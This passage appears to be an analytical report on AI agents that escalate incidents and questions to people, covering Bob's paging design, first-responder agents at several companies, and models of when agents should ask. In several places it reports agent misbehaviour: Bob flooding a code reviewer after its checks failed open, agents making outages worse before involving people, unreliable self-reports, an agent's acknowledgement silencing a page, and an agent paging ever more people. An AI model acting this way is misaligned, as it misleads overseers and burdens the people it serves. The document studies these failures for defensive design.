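| Red | Irreversible or customer-affecting trouble, such as with data, billing, secrets or core infrastructure | Text message first, at any hour |
| Yellow | Repeated minor failures, and errors that customers see but that someone can reverse | Email and a direct message on the chat app Discord, then a text message if Erik hasn't acknowledged within 15 minutes |
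| Green | Information only | Daily digest |

These classes are close to Evernote's three priorities. The 15-minute limit is also ordinary on-call practice. According to GitLab's *Incident Roles*, an alert that nobody acknowledges within 15 minutes goes to the incident manager on call. Bob has no second person to try, so it contacts Erik again through a louder channel.

A text message is a weak choice for the most urgent class because a phone in silent mode may not make a sound. PagerDuty's suggested sequence includes a phone call after one minute. Bob's post also gives no waiting time before a second attempt if Erik sleeps through a red message.

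### Quiet hours

Erik's quiet hours run from 22:00 to 07:00, Stockholm time. Bob still escalates red incidents during these hours. It escalates a yellow incident in the usual sequence if customers are having trouble at that moment, and otherwise includes it in a batch of messages at 07:00. Bob therefore has to know whether a fault is already affecting someone, which is Ewaschuk's test of harm to users.

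An optional exception would lift quiet hours for yellow incidents when Erik's home automation system detects that he is awake, for instance from his phone use. Bob is leaving it off until a week of measurements shows how often the signal is wrong. Even if the signal is accurate, Erik may be awake at 02:00 and not want to work.

### A rotated login key at 02:00

Suppose the login service replaces the key with which it signs users' sessions, but the website still has the old one. At 02:00 the website starts to reject every session. Bob finds the cause and stops, because only Erik may change the key. What Erik receives depends on which system has the fault and which colour Bob gives it:

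| Colour | Live service, customers locked out | Test system, no customers |
|---|---|---|
| Red | Text message at 02:00 | Text message at 02:00 |
| Yellow | Email and Discord at 02:00, text message at 02:15 | Morning batch at 07:00 |

On the live service, the fault fits the definition of red because it affects customers, and also that of yellow because installing the right key would reverse it. The yellow route would probably prolong the fault for customers by 15 minutes, since an email is unlikely to wake Erik.

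A fault on the test system should wait until morning because it harms nobody. But the sample message in Bob's post marks this same fault on a test system as red. If Bob followed the sample at 02:00, it would wake Erik unnecessarily.

Red probably marks both urgency and repairs that Bob may not make, since the sample gives it as the reason that Bob stopped and needs Erik. A change to a login key needs Erik's authority on any system, but it is urgent only if customers are locked out. Evernote separates priority from severity, and Bob's design similarly needs separate labels for who may make a repair and how soon it is needed. The test-system fault would then be labelled as a repair that only Erik may make, due by morning.

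As with Ines's agents, separate software could set the urgency, here by counting rejected sessions from real accounts and checking a list of test systems.

### The message and its "stopped" line

Every message has the same format, so that Erik can decide at 03:00 whether to get up without opening a laptop. The subject line has at most 80 characters and names the colour, the service and the fault. The body gives:

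- the incident number and the time of detection
- Bob's diagnosis
- what Bob has done
- a suggested repair
- a link to the ledger
- the reply that acknowledges the message

The post's text message format is useful but has two small faults. The post limits the body to six lines, but its sample has seven. The sample also gives the time in UTC, which is two hours behind Stockholm in summer and could confuse someone half awake.

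From the line "Bob action: stopped" in the sample, Erik knows that Bob has reached the limit of its authority and that he must do the rest. The line would make no sense in an ordinary page, because a threshold alert on an error count never attempts a repair. In an approval request, Bob would instead ask Erik to permit a repair it was ready to make.

Erik also needs to know what Bob did before it stopped. In Surfing Complexity's *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (2026), Hochstein worries about agents that try to repair a complex outage, make it worse and only then involve a person. That person has to work out what the agents did as well as what originally went wrong. A line such as "restarted login service twice, no effect, stopped" would tell Erik what Bob did. Software should write this line from the record of Bob's commands, because agents' own reports of their work are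 often unreliable. The software should also block further changes by Bob, so that "stopped" remains true while Erik works.

Google has a broader version of this block. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe emergency controls that let engineers pause every agent action in progress or withdraw the agents' permission to act alone.

### When an acknowledgement should stop the pages

Erik can acknowledge a message by email, Discord or text message, or by typing a command. The first acknowledgement cancels any further escalation. A fifth method, which Bob has designed but not switched on, would count it as an acknowledgement when Erik's phone moves from one zone to another, such as out of the house. That is poor evidence that he has seen the message, since he could take his phone out with him without reading it.

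As in the paging services, an acknowledgement means only that Erik has seen the message. Bob then never pages him again about that incident. If Erik hasn't started the repair within an hour for red or four hours for yellow, Bob adds a note to the ledger. According to the post, repeated pages would encourage Erik to acknowledge them just to stop the noise, and then not fix the fault.

This is the weakest part of the design. If one reply permanently stops the pages, Erik has even more reason to send an empty one. The follow-up note also goes to the ledger, where Bob's earlier warnings sat unread. If Erik acknowledges the live login failure at 02:05 and falls asleep again, Bob writes its note at about 03:05, and customers stay locked out until Erik wakes up.

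tianpan.co's *The On-Call Runbook That Assumed a Human Would Read the Page* separates two meanings of "acknowledged": "I saw this" and "I am now responsible for this". In the article's example, an agent summarises an alert in a chat channel and ends with the word "Acknowledged". The incident commander reads it in bed and goes back to sleep, and nobody handles the outage for 41 minutes. The article would let anyone, including an agent, mark a page as received. Only the person on shift could mark it as owned, with a credential that agents don't have, and only that would stop the escalation.

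Some products already let agents acknowledge pages. Microsoft documents an agent that picks up PagerDuty incidents within a minute or two and acknowledges, resolves or escalates them, depending on its response plan. If the plan lets the agent acknowledge a page before determining whether it can help, the acknowledgement may stop the calls to the engineer.

An "ack" only confirms that the page was received, but Bob treats it as if someone had taken responsibility for the incident. For red incidents, Bob could instead pause for 20 minutes after an "ack" and treat a second reply, such as "mine", as taking responsibility. If Erik sent only "ack" at 02:05 and customers still couldn't log in at 02:25, Bob would text him again. Bob's existing rule is good enough for the test system.

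### Three escalations, then an alert about the alerts

Bob may escalate the same incident at most three times in 24 hours. The cap is meant to keep a stuck playbook from contacting Erik on every retry. After the third message, Bob mutes the incident and raises a separate critical alert that the escalation system has reached its limit. Human engineers rarely need such a rule, because a person who gets no answer three times will usually wonder why.

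Bob had already flooded one recipient with requests. In March 2026, its monitoring script posted more than 45 requests to an automated code reviewer in six hours, 11 of them on one proposed change within 19 minutes. Bob's *How I Debugged My Own Spam* (2026) traces this to six faults, including outdated records and safety checks that let requests through when the checks failed. One of Bob's fixes set off more requests. Erik noticed the problem and told Bob.

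The new cap might not stop a similar flood, because it counts messages by incident number, and the sample's number is the date and time of detection. If a faulty script recorded the same login failure as a new incident every ten minutes, Bob could send Erik three messages about each one, or up to 18 an hour. A limit on all of Bob's messages to Erik would prevent this.

Bob's post doesn't name another channel or person for the separate alert, so the alert may go to Erik through the same channels that have just failed three times. Bob needs a backup person for live emergencies, or at least an automatic notice to customers about the fault.

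### Who may let an agent interrupt people

Bob designed its own rules for when to interrupt Erik. That is acceptable here because Erik both maintains the agent and receives its messages, so he can change the rules if they bother him. In a company, the engineer who connects an agent to the paging service may not be the person it pages.

tianpan.co's *The Agent Paged Me at 3 AM* argues that companies wrongly treat paging as a technical permission, which whoever manages the access key can grant. The article would give the decision to the owner of the on-call schedule. That person would approve which agents may page, how often and how urgently, and could withdraw the permission in under a minute.

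The article suggests caps for each channel and each recipient, and a daily cap on everything an agent sends to people. Software outside the agent would enforce these caps, because an agent may lose track of an instruction in its prompt. When an agent reaches a cap, its message would go into a queue for someone to read later. The daily cap would end some failures that caps on each recipient would not, such as one in the article where an agent treats an engineer's silence as a new fault, pages the engineer's manager too, and then keeps adding people.

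By this standard, Ines can let her agents wake her, but they can wake the online shop's on-call engineers only if that team has agreed to it before an emergency such as a leaked payment key. The article also says a person should approve the first page of each new kind. That is impractical if the first one is a real emergency at 02:00, so the team could give its approval during a daytime drill.

### What Bob had tested

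When the post appeared on May 10, 2026, Bob could receive text messages but not send them. The red route therefore lacked its first step, and yellow messages could go only to email and Discord. Bob was testing those two channels with an invented yellow incident every few days, to check that the right message arrived within 30 seconds. Bob could add text messages once it had gone a week with no false alarms and with working acknowledgements. Bob doesn't appear to have published any results since.

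Only two or three such tests fit in a week. A system that failed half the time would still pass three in a row one time in eight. Invented incidents also can't show how often Bob would give a real fault the wrong colour, or whether a text message would wake Erik.

### Agents that answer first at larger companies

Microsoft has published results from agents that handle incidents first in the network behind its Azure cloud. Malik (2026), in *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale*, describes four agents that classify an incident, plan a repair, carry it out and check the result. If the check fails, the system reverses the repair. It involves a person if:

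- the incident differs too much from known patterns
- an agent has too little confidence in its diagnosis or plan
- the repair could affect too many devices or services
- one of the agents doesn't respond in time

The last two conditions don't depend on an agent's assessment of its own work. When the agents can't finish the job, they still give the engineer their findings and suggested actions.

*From Reactive to Autonomous* (Malik, 2026) reports that the system resolves more than 90% of incidents in well-understood categories without a person. It makes an unneeded repair in less than 5% of cases, and customers noticed none of these repairs. There were about 3,000 incidents a day before the change, and the success rate for "qualified" incidents is 96.6%. The system started with 12 categories of incident and covered 47 six months later. While engineers still approved every action, 94% of its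 recommendations were accurate.

These rates leave out the share of incidents that qualify, so we can't tell from them how much work remains for people. If half qualified, people would still handle about 1,550 incidents a day, including the 1,500 that didn't qualify and 51 that the agents couldn't resolve. The agents could also make as many as 75 unnecessary repairs a day. Malik works for Microsoft, and the figures describe the company's own system.

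Other companies report how accurate their agents are. At Adobe, the agent in *Agentic Observability* located the fault correctly in 88.4% of 250 alerts, compared with 82.4% for engineers on similar earlier alerts. Wix's *When AI Becomes Your On-Call Teammate* describes AirBot, an agent that investigates failures in data processing. Engineers accepted 28 of its 180 proposed code changes without editing them. If late data from another team caused the failure, AirBot alerts that team instead of the first engineer.

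The agent at Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform, makes a decision closer to Bob's, because it suppresses alerts that need no action instead of paging anyone. *Bian Que* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports that engineers confirmed 80% of its diagnoses. After Kuaishou introduced this agent and two others that try to prevent faults, alerts fell by 75%, and the share that needed no action fell from 80% to 15%. For every 100 alerts before the change, of which 20 needed action, there were 25 afterwards, of which about 21 needed action. So the agent doesn't seem to suppress many alerts about real problems, but these totals can't rule out a few serious mistakes.

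The Kuaishou agent also needed continued feedback from engineers. In a 13-day trial without it, the agent's accuracy fell from about 75% to 32%, while a version that received feedback stayed at roughly 80% or better. Erik will probably need to keep correcting Bob's classifications as the service changes.

People may ignore an agent that is often wrong. Elastic, a software company, found that its security analysts stopped reading an agent's summaries when only 60% of its verdicts were correct. Elastic gave the agent more context, including how analysts had closed similar cases in the past 30 days, and the figure rose to 92%. Elastic counts a verdict as correct if it matches the analyst's reason for closing the case. Analysts can now close a case as "AI correct" with one click, so anyone who clicks without checking raises the score.

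None of these figures measures how often an agent fails to wake someone when it should. Anthropic's *Claude on call* describes using Claude as the first responder when the system that tests the company's code fails. Each night, Claude uses written criteria to decide whether to page an engineer or wait until morning, but Anthropic gives no error rate. Claude's first analysis appears a median of 14 minutes after an incident opens. That is nearly all the time that Bob's design allows for a data leak, so an urgent page shouldn't wait for the analysis.

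Erik could measure this error by marking every item in the 07:00 batch that should have woken him. If he found none among 300 held messages, the true rate would probably be below 1%. At one held message a night, collecting 300 would take about ten months.

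## Several agents, one person: a 2026 model of when to ask and whom to answer first

Bob messages Erik when it has reached the limit of its authority and can do nothing more. An agent that only lacks information can instead look for the answer, guess, or work on another part of the task. If it asks, its question competes with those of every other agent that relies on the same person. Decision theorists worked out how to value a piece of information in the 1960s, and researchers have since applied the method to agents' questions.

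### When a single question is worth asking

The *value of information* is how much better a decision should turn out, on average, with an answer than without it. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, have an agent ask only when this value exceeds the cost of the question:

net value of a question = expected result with the answer − expected result of acting now − cost of asking

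Suppose Agent 3 is 70% sure that Ines wants the shop's time zone in the order export, and a wrong guess would waste 30 minutes of her time. Guessing would waste nine minutes on average (0.3 × 30), so a question that takes her five minutes is worth asking. If the agent were 90% sure, guessing would waste only three minutes on average, and it should guess. Now suppose Agent 7 is 99% sure that nobody uses the old customer records, but losing them would mean 100 hours of work if it were wrong. The expected loss is an hour, so it should ask. A rule to ask whenever an agent is less than 95% sure would get the last two cases wrong.

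A language model estimates how likely each possible answer is and predicts how the decision would change after each reply. The agent asks the most valuable question and repeats the process until no question is worth asking. Dong and colleagues tested this method with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on four tasks: guessing an animal, diagnosing a disease, choosing a flight, and shopping from an incomplete request.

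Two examples show how the stakes affect when to stop asking. An agent lost 0.05 points for each question and earned 1 point for identifying an animal or 10 for a correct diagnosis. An agent that kept asking until it was 90% confident needed 17 questions to settle on an alpaca. The value-of-information agent gave the same answer after eight, when it was 55% confident. In the medical case, the agent using the confidence rule stopped after nine questions with a wrong diagnosis, while the value-of-information agent asked 13 and changed its diagnosis.

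The researchers report that the method matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, even though they had tuned the alternatives for each task. That count looks slightly generous. With GPT-4.1, for instance, asking a fixed 20 questions scored a little higher in the guessing games (14.40 against 14.14). The method also did worse at the two highest penalties per question they tried. When the penalty was 0.2 points, an agent that never asked scored 0 and the value-of-information agent scored −0.96. The value-of-information agent therefore asked too much when penalties were highest, possibly because the models misjudged their own uncertainty.

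The method also applies the same penalty to every question. With twelve agents, the penalty should be higher when others are waiting for Ines, because answering one agent delays the rest.

### A model with one person and several agents

*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) builds that delay into a mathematical model. The model divides time into periods, each long enough for one search of the records or one unit of other work. Each agent has one task and lacks one piece of information. It completes the task once it has done its other work and has the missing information, either from a search or from the person.

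In each period, an agent can either search or work. If it sends a question, it can carry on while the question stays open. The person is available in only some periods and answers at most one question in each. A central program has information on all the tasks and selects what each agent does and which question the person answers.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| a | Chance that the person is available in a given period |
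| p | Chance that the missing information is in the records |
| α | Chance that one search finds the information, if it is there |
| w | Cost of each period in which the task is unfinished; higher for urgent tasks |
| c | Cost of one search |
| κ | Cost of notifying the person about a question |
| η | Cost of the person's time for one answer |

The program tries to keep the expected total as low as possible:

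total cost = sum over all tasks of (w × periods until finished + c × searches + κ × questions sent + η × answers)

A question can interrupt someone who never has to answer it, so the burden of being notified is separate from the burden of answering. On-call engineers know this from alerts that clear by themselves after the phone has rung.

Each failed search makes it less likely that the records contain the information at all. After k failures, the chance that the next search succeeds is:

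q(k) = p × α × (1 − α)^k ÷ (1 − p + p × (1 − α)^k)

If p is 0.6 and α is 0.5, the first search has a 30% chance of success. The chance drops to 21% after one failure, 8% after three and 2% after five.

### How long to search before asking

The simplest case is an agent that has finished its other work and has no competition for the person's time. Wang and colleagues prove that it should search until a certain number of searches have failed and then ask. While the question is open and the person is away, the agent should keep searching as long as:

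q(k) × (η + w ÷ a) > c

A successful search saves the cost of an answer and an average wait of 1 ÷ a periods, so the left side is the expected saving from one more search. Suppose that an answer and a period of delay each cost 1, a search costs 0.1 and the person is available half the time. With p and α as before, the agent should keep searching until five searches have failed. When it should ask depends on the cost of notifying the person:

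| Cost of notifying | Failed searches before asking | What the agent does while the person is away |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 or less | None | Searches until it has five failures |
| 3 | One | Searches until it has five failures |
| 8 | Three | Searches until it has five failures |
| 60 | Six | Waits |

The same agent should therefore behave differently at different hours. At 15:00 Ines can glance at a question, so the agent should ask at once and search while it waits. At 02:00 the notification would wake her, so the agent should search much longer before asking. An instruction such as "always check the records three times before asking" would suit only one of these situations.

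### Why an agent with other work should ask sooner

An agent that still has work to do may seem to have less reason to ask, since it can keep busy. The model shows that the opposite can be true. In the next example, a single search is enough to tell whether the information is in the records, with a 50% chance that it is. A search costs 0.1, the person is available half the time, and the other costs are all 1. The formulas give these expected totals:

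| Other work left | Search first, ask only if that fails | Ask at once |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.10 | 3.30 |
| One unit | 3.60 | 3.55 |

An agent with nothing else to do should try a promising search before asking the person, because it would otherwise sit idle while waiting for an answer. An agent with other work can do that work while it waits, whereas searching would take time away from it. When the agent has other work, the chance that the person has to answer rises from 50% to 75%.

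The difference in cost is small here, but the number of questions is often affected. When agents could search repeatedly, one more unit of work raised the expected number of answers in at least 88% of the settings tested. With four tasks, it did so in 59% to 91% of cases, depending on how much work each task already had.

Agent 3 is in this position if it notices the missing time zone while it still has to write most of the export. It should send the question immediately and build everything that doesn't depend on the answer. If it saves the question until it has nothing else to do, it will be idle until Ines replies.

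### Questions that an agent can take back

In the model, an agent can keep searching after it asks a question, and it withdraws the question if it finds the answer first. Some software makes an agent stop searching once it asks. Wang and colleagues compare the two arrangements using the agent with one unit of work left.

Without withdrawal, the agent does best to search first, at an expected cost of 3.60. With withdrawal, it should ask at once and search if the person is away, which costs 3.55:

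| Item | Change in expected cost with withdrawal |
|---|---|
| Delay | −0.75 |
| Searches | −0.05 |
| Notifications | +0.50 |
| Answers | +0.25 |
| Total | −0.05 |

The person now answers 75% of the time instead of 50%. A manager who counted only answered questions would see a 50% increase and might switch withdrawal off, even though it lowers the total cost. When agents could search repeatedly, withdrawal lowered the cost in every setting, by an average of 1.9% to 6.6%. It also increased the number of answers in 19% to 40% of settings.

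The number of interruptions is a poor measure of how well agents use a person's time. Ines would also need to know how long her agents waited and how much they spent on searching. But the result depends on the penalty the model assigns to interrupting her. If the penalty for a notification were more than 1.1 instead of 1, the agent should search first even with withdrawal. An arrangement that makes sense during office hours could easily be wrong at night, when interruptions are more disruptive.

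Paging services already do something similar. PagerDuty closes a page when the alert behind it clears. That alert clears because monitoring software has measured that the error rate is back to normal, whereas an agent withdraws a question because it believes it has found the right answer, and it may have read an outdated document. Ines's morning report should therefore list each withdrawn question, with the answer the agent used and its source. She could then correct mistakes she would otherwise never see.

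An agent must not withdraw an approval request in this way. Agent 7 might find an old message in which Ines allowed a similar deletion, but that isn't permission to delete these records. In the model, p is zero for an approval request because no search can replace the person's decision.

### Which question to answer first

On-call teams usually deal with the most severe problem first. Wang and colleagues use an example with three tasks to show that no fixed ranking of this kind is always best. In the example, the agents have no other work left, the person is always available, and one search shows whether the records contain the information. A search costs 0.01, and notifying and answering cost 0.05 each.

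| Task | Cost of each period of delay | Chance that a search finds the answer |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 75% |
| B | 1 | 10% |
| C | 0.5 | 0% |

Suppose that only A and B are waiting. While the person answers one question, the other agent searches. The first period costs 5 in delay, 0.10 for the question and answer, and 0.01 for the search, or 5.11 in all. If the search fails, the remaining task costs one more period of delay and another 0.10:

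A first: 5.11 + 0.90 × 1.10 = 6.100

B first: 5.11 + 0.25 × 4.10 = 6.135

The person should answer A, the urgent task. When C is waiting too, the first period costs 5.61. What remains afterwards depends on the search. C alone costs 0.60 more, B and C together cost 2.20, and A and C together cost 5.20:

A first: 5.61 + 0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 2.20 = 7.650

B first: 5.61 + 0.75 × 0.60 + 0.25 × 5.20 = 7.360

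Now the person should answer B, although A and B haven't changed. A's agent will probably find its own answer, but B and C will probably both need the person, so answering B at once shortens that queue.

A score calculated from each task alone would have to rank A above B in the first case and below B in the second, which is impossible. Severity levels are scores of this kind, so they can only approximate the best order.

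They may still be a good approximation. The researchers generated 4,000 random sets of three tasks and kept the 3,942 in which one of the first two tasks clearly should be answered before the other. Adding the third task reversed that order in 2.0% of them and changed the best decision in only 0.8%. Even in the example, answering A first leads to a loss only 4% larger than answering B first. Ines would probably lose more by misjudging a task's urgency than by ignoring such reversals.

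Answering in order of urgency is exactly right when no search can help, the agents have no other work and every answer takes the same time. This follows from a scheduling rule that Wayne Smith published in 1956. If the answers take different amounts of time, the rule ranks tasks by their urgency divided by the time their answers need. Ines should then spend 15 seconds approving a small change before she starts a half-hour code review, unless the review is at least 120 times as urgent.

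### Putting a price on making others wait

A computer can find the best plan for a few tasks by working through every possible situation, but the number of situations grows exponentially with the number of tasks. Wang and colleagues therefore propose an approximation, the Pairwise Coordination Policy (PCP):

- It calculates the lowest expected cost of each task if that task had the person to itself.
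- It calculates the lowest expected cost of each pair of tasks if they shared the person. The increase over their separate costs is the price of sharing.
- It estimates the future cost of all the tasks by adding the separate costs and the prices for every pair.
- In each period, it chooses the actions with the lowest immediate cost plus estimated future cost, and then repeats the calculation.

For example, suppose two agents can do nothing until the person answers, and the person is available half the time. Each period of delay adds a penalty of 4 for one task and 1 for the other. The less urgent task waits two extra periods on average, so the price of sharing is 2.

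The researchers tested PCP on 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, for which they could also calculate the optimum:

| Rule | Mean cost above the optimum | PCP's mean saving over the rule |
|---|---|---|
| PCP | 0.07% | |
| Each agent decides as if it had the person to itself | 1.24% | 1.1% |
| Never search; ask about the most urgent task first | 30.9% | 18.2% |
| Finish other work, search once, then ask | 43.1% | 28.7% |
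| Never search; ask in random order | 58.8% | 30.6% |

PCP's savings of 18% to 31% over the last three rules come mostly from sensible decisions about each task, such as when a search is worth doing. Coordination between tasks adds only about 1% on average, although it saved 17.4% in one case. Coordination matters more as the number of agents grows. In separate simulations, its average saving rose from 2.3% with four tasks to 12.1% with 48. Someone with three agents could safely do without PCP, but a company whose staff each supervise dozens might want it.

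PCP saves by making agents search more. An agent that optimizes only for its own task will skip a resource-intensive search with a small chance of success. But a successful search leaves the person free to help another agent, and PCP includes that benefit when deciding whether to search.

Wang and colleagues also prove that PCP is optimal when at most two tasks still lack information. When no remaining search can succeed, they prove that it does at most twice as badly as the optimal policy. In 180 simulated cases of this kind, it was never more than 6% worse than optimal.

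While searches can still succeed, the guarantee holds only if the cost estimate is nearly consistent from one period to the next, with errors that are small compared with the cost of delay in that period. If the errors never exceed 5% of that cost in either direction, PCP's cost is at most 10.5% above the optimum. Checking the condition in full takes about as much computing as finding the optimum, so someone running 48 agents can't use that check to confirm that the guarantee applies.

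PCP also needs estimates of how often searches succeed and how often the person is available. With wrong estimates, its average cost on a set of four-task cases rose from 0.10% to at most 0.74% above the optimum. The worst single case, 10.3% above the optimum, occurred when the estimate of the person's availability was too low. With that estimate, the simpler rule that ignores other agents did better on average.

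### A trial with language models

The researchers then had a language model, gpt-6.1-sol, do the tasks. Each agent had to choose the cheapest of four suppliers that could deliver within a time limit, but its instructions left out the limit. It could extract prices and calculate costs without knowing the limit. A search returned six documents, at least five of them misleading, such as drafts and requirements for other purchases. A script played the person and always gave the correct limit.

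Each set had four tasks, and the researchers ran ten sets in each of four settings. These were the mean costs:

| Person available | Cost of a search | PCP | Each agent for itself | Never search | Search once, then ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 0.1 | 12.6 | 12.9 | 13.4 | 20.1 |
| Always | 1.5 | 13.4 | 13.4 | 13.4 | 25.3 |
| A quarter of the time | 0.1 | 31.5 | 33.1 | 42.1 | 44.5 |
| A quarter of the time | 1.5 | 40.3 | 46.6 | 46.6 | 45.4 |

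PCP had the lowest cost or tied for it in every setting. Coordinating the agents clearly helped only when the person was rarely available and searches had a high cost. In that case, PCP's cost was on average 11.2% lower than that of agents that decided for themselves, because those agents asked all four questions and never searched, while PCP asked three.

Ten sets are too few to establish that figure, because the savings varied so much between sets (a standard deviation of 27.2 percentage points) that the average could be due to chance. A simulation of 5,000 sets under the same conditions gave an average saving of 9.4%, which is stronger evidence that the saving is real within the model.

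The agents made all 640 supplier choices correctly. They recognised all 91 successful searches and rejected all 276 sets of documents that didn't contain the limit. A current model can therefore follow the procedure when one document is clearly authoritative, but these results don't show how the agents would do with a company's real files or how a real person would react to the questions.

### How quickly an answer loses its value

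While an agent waits for an answer, it can do useful work only if it knows which parts of the task don't depend on that answer. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured what happens when an agent continues without missing information and receives it later. They took 84 tasks from three existing agent tests, each task with something missing from its instructions, and ran four models on them more than 6,000 times in total.

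The agents couldn't ask questions. Instead, the researchers supplied the missing information after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the actions that a fully informed agent would need. They also ran each task with complete instructions and with no clarification at all. The scores below show how often at least one of three attempts succeeded. They come from MCP-Atlas, a test of short tasks with software tools:

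| What was missing | Complete instructions | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | No clarification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, such as the kind of result wanted | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Input, such as which data to use | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.33 |

An early answer about the goal was almost as good as complete instructions, but most of the benefit was gone by 30%. In one task, the user wanted data for a spreadsheet and the agents produced a different format by default. When they were told the format at 10%, they used it from the start. At 50%, two of the three models had to throw away several steps, and at 90% all of them had already finished in the wrong format. Answers about inputs lost their value more gradually, partly because agents could find some of the data by exploring.

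The summary of *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* states that a clarification in the second half of a task is worse than none. The detailed results don't support this as a general rule. In the test on repairing software, agents that learned the goal 90% of the way through the task succeeded 71% of the time, compared with 46% for agents that never learned it. The steep decline on MCP-Atlas is based on only 18 combinations of task and model. In the third test, on office work, agents failed so often even with complete instructions that timing made little visible difference.

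Escalation policies set time limits by the clock, but these results suggest that the deadline for an agent's question should depend on how far the agent is through its task. If one of Ines's agents starts a five-hour task at 22:00 and is unsure of the goal, her answer helps most before about 22:30. She would do better to have every agent state its understanding of the goal before she goes to bed.

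She may not be able to rely on the agents to ask such questions in time. Gulati and colleagues also ran 300 sessions in which three models could ask at any point, and a prompt warned them that information might be missing. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. These models date from late 2025, and newer ones may do better.

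Agents are worse still at asking for information they will need only later. In *Ask Now, Use Later*, Wu, Zou and colleagues (2026) gave agents a series of everyday tasks during which they could ask a simulated user about lasting preferences, such as avoiding crowded events. The agents then had to act while the user was away. Eight models made the right choice in 15% to 24% of cases, compared with 83% to 97% when the researchers told them the preference. Instructions to ask about preferences closed at most 15.5% of that gap. When the researchers made agents ask one question per session, most of the questions were irrelevant. Ines is therefore better off writing down her preferences than waiting for her agents to ask.

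### Guesses, wrong answers and batches

Wang and colleagues assume that every answer and every successful search is correct, and that agents never proceed on a guess. In practice, answers and search results can be wrong, and agents do act on guesses. Dong and colleagues' method allows for guessing but handles only one agent at a time. Ines can't use either method to decide which of twelve agents should guess so that she has time for the others.

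The model also assumes that the person answers at most one question per period and is equally likely to be available in each. People more often answer several questions in a row. If Ines answers twelve questions in an hour-long session, their order changes each agent's wait by minutes, but an agent that misses the session could wait hours longer. An agent that expects her at 14:00 should therefore have its question ready by then, even if another search looks worthwhile. The researchers list such sessions as future work.

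In the model, every answer is an equal burden on the person, whether it is the first that day or the fiftieth. But the testers in Anthropic's experiment caught fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, so a realistic burden would rise with each request.

Finally, each answer in the model helps only one task, but renewing the expired credential would free three agents. After merging their messages, the software should give the resulting question the combined urgency of all three tasks.
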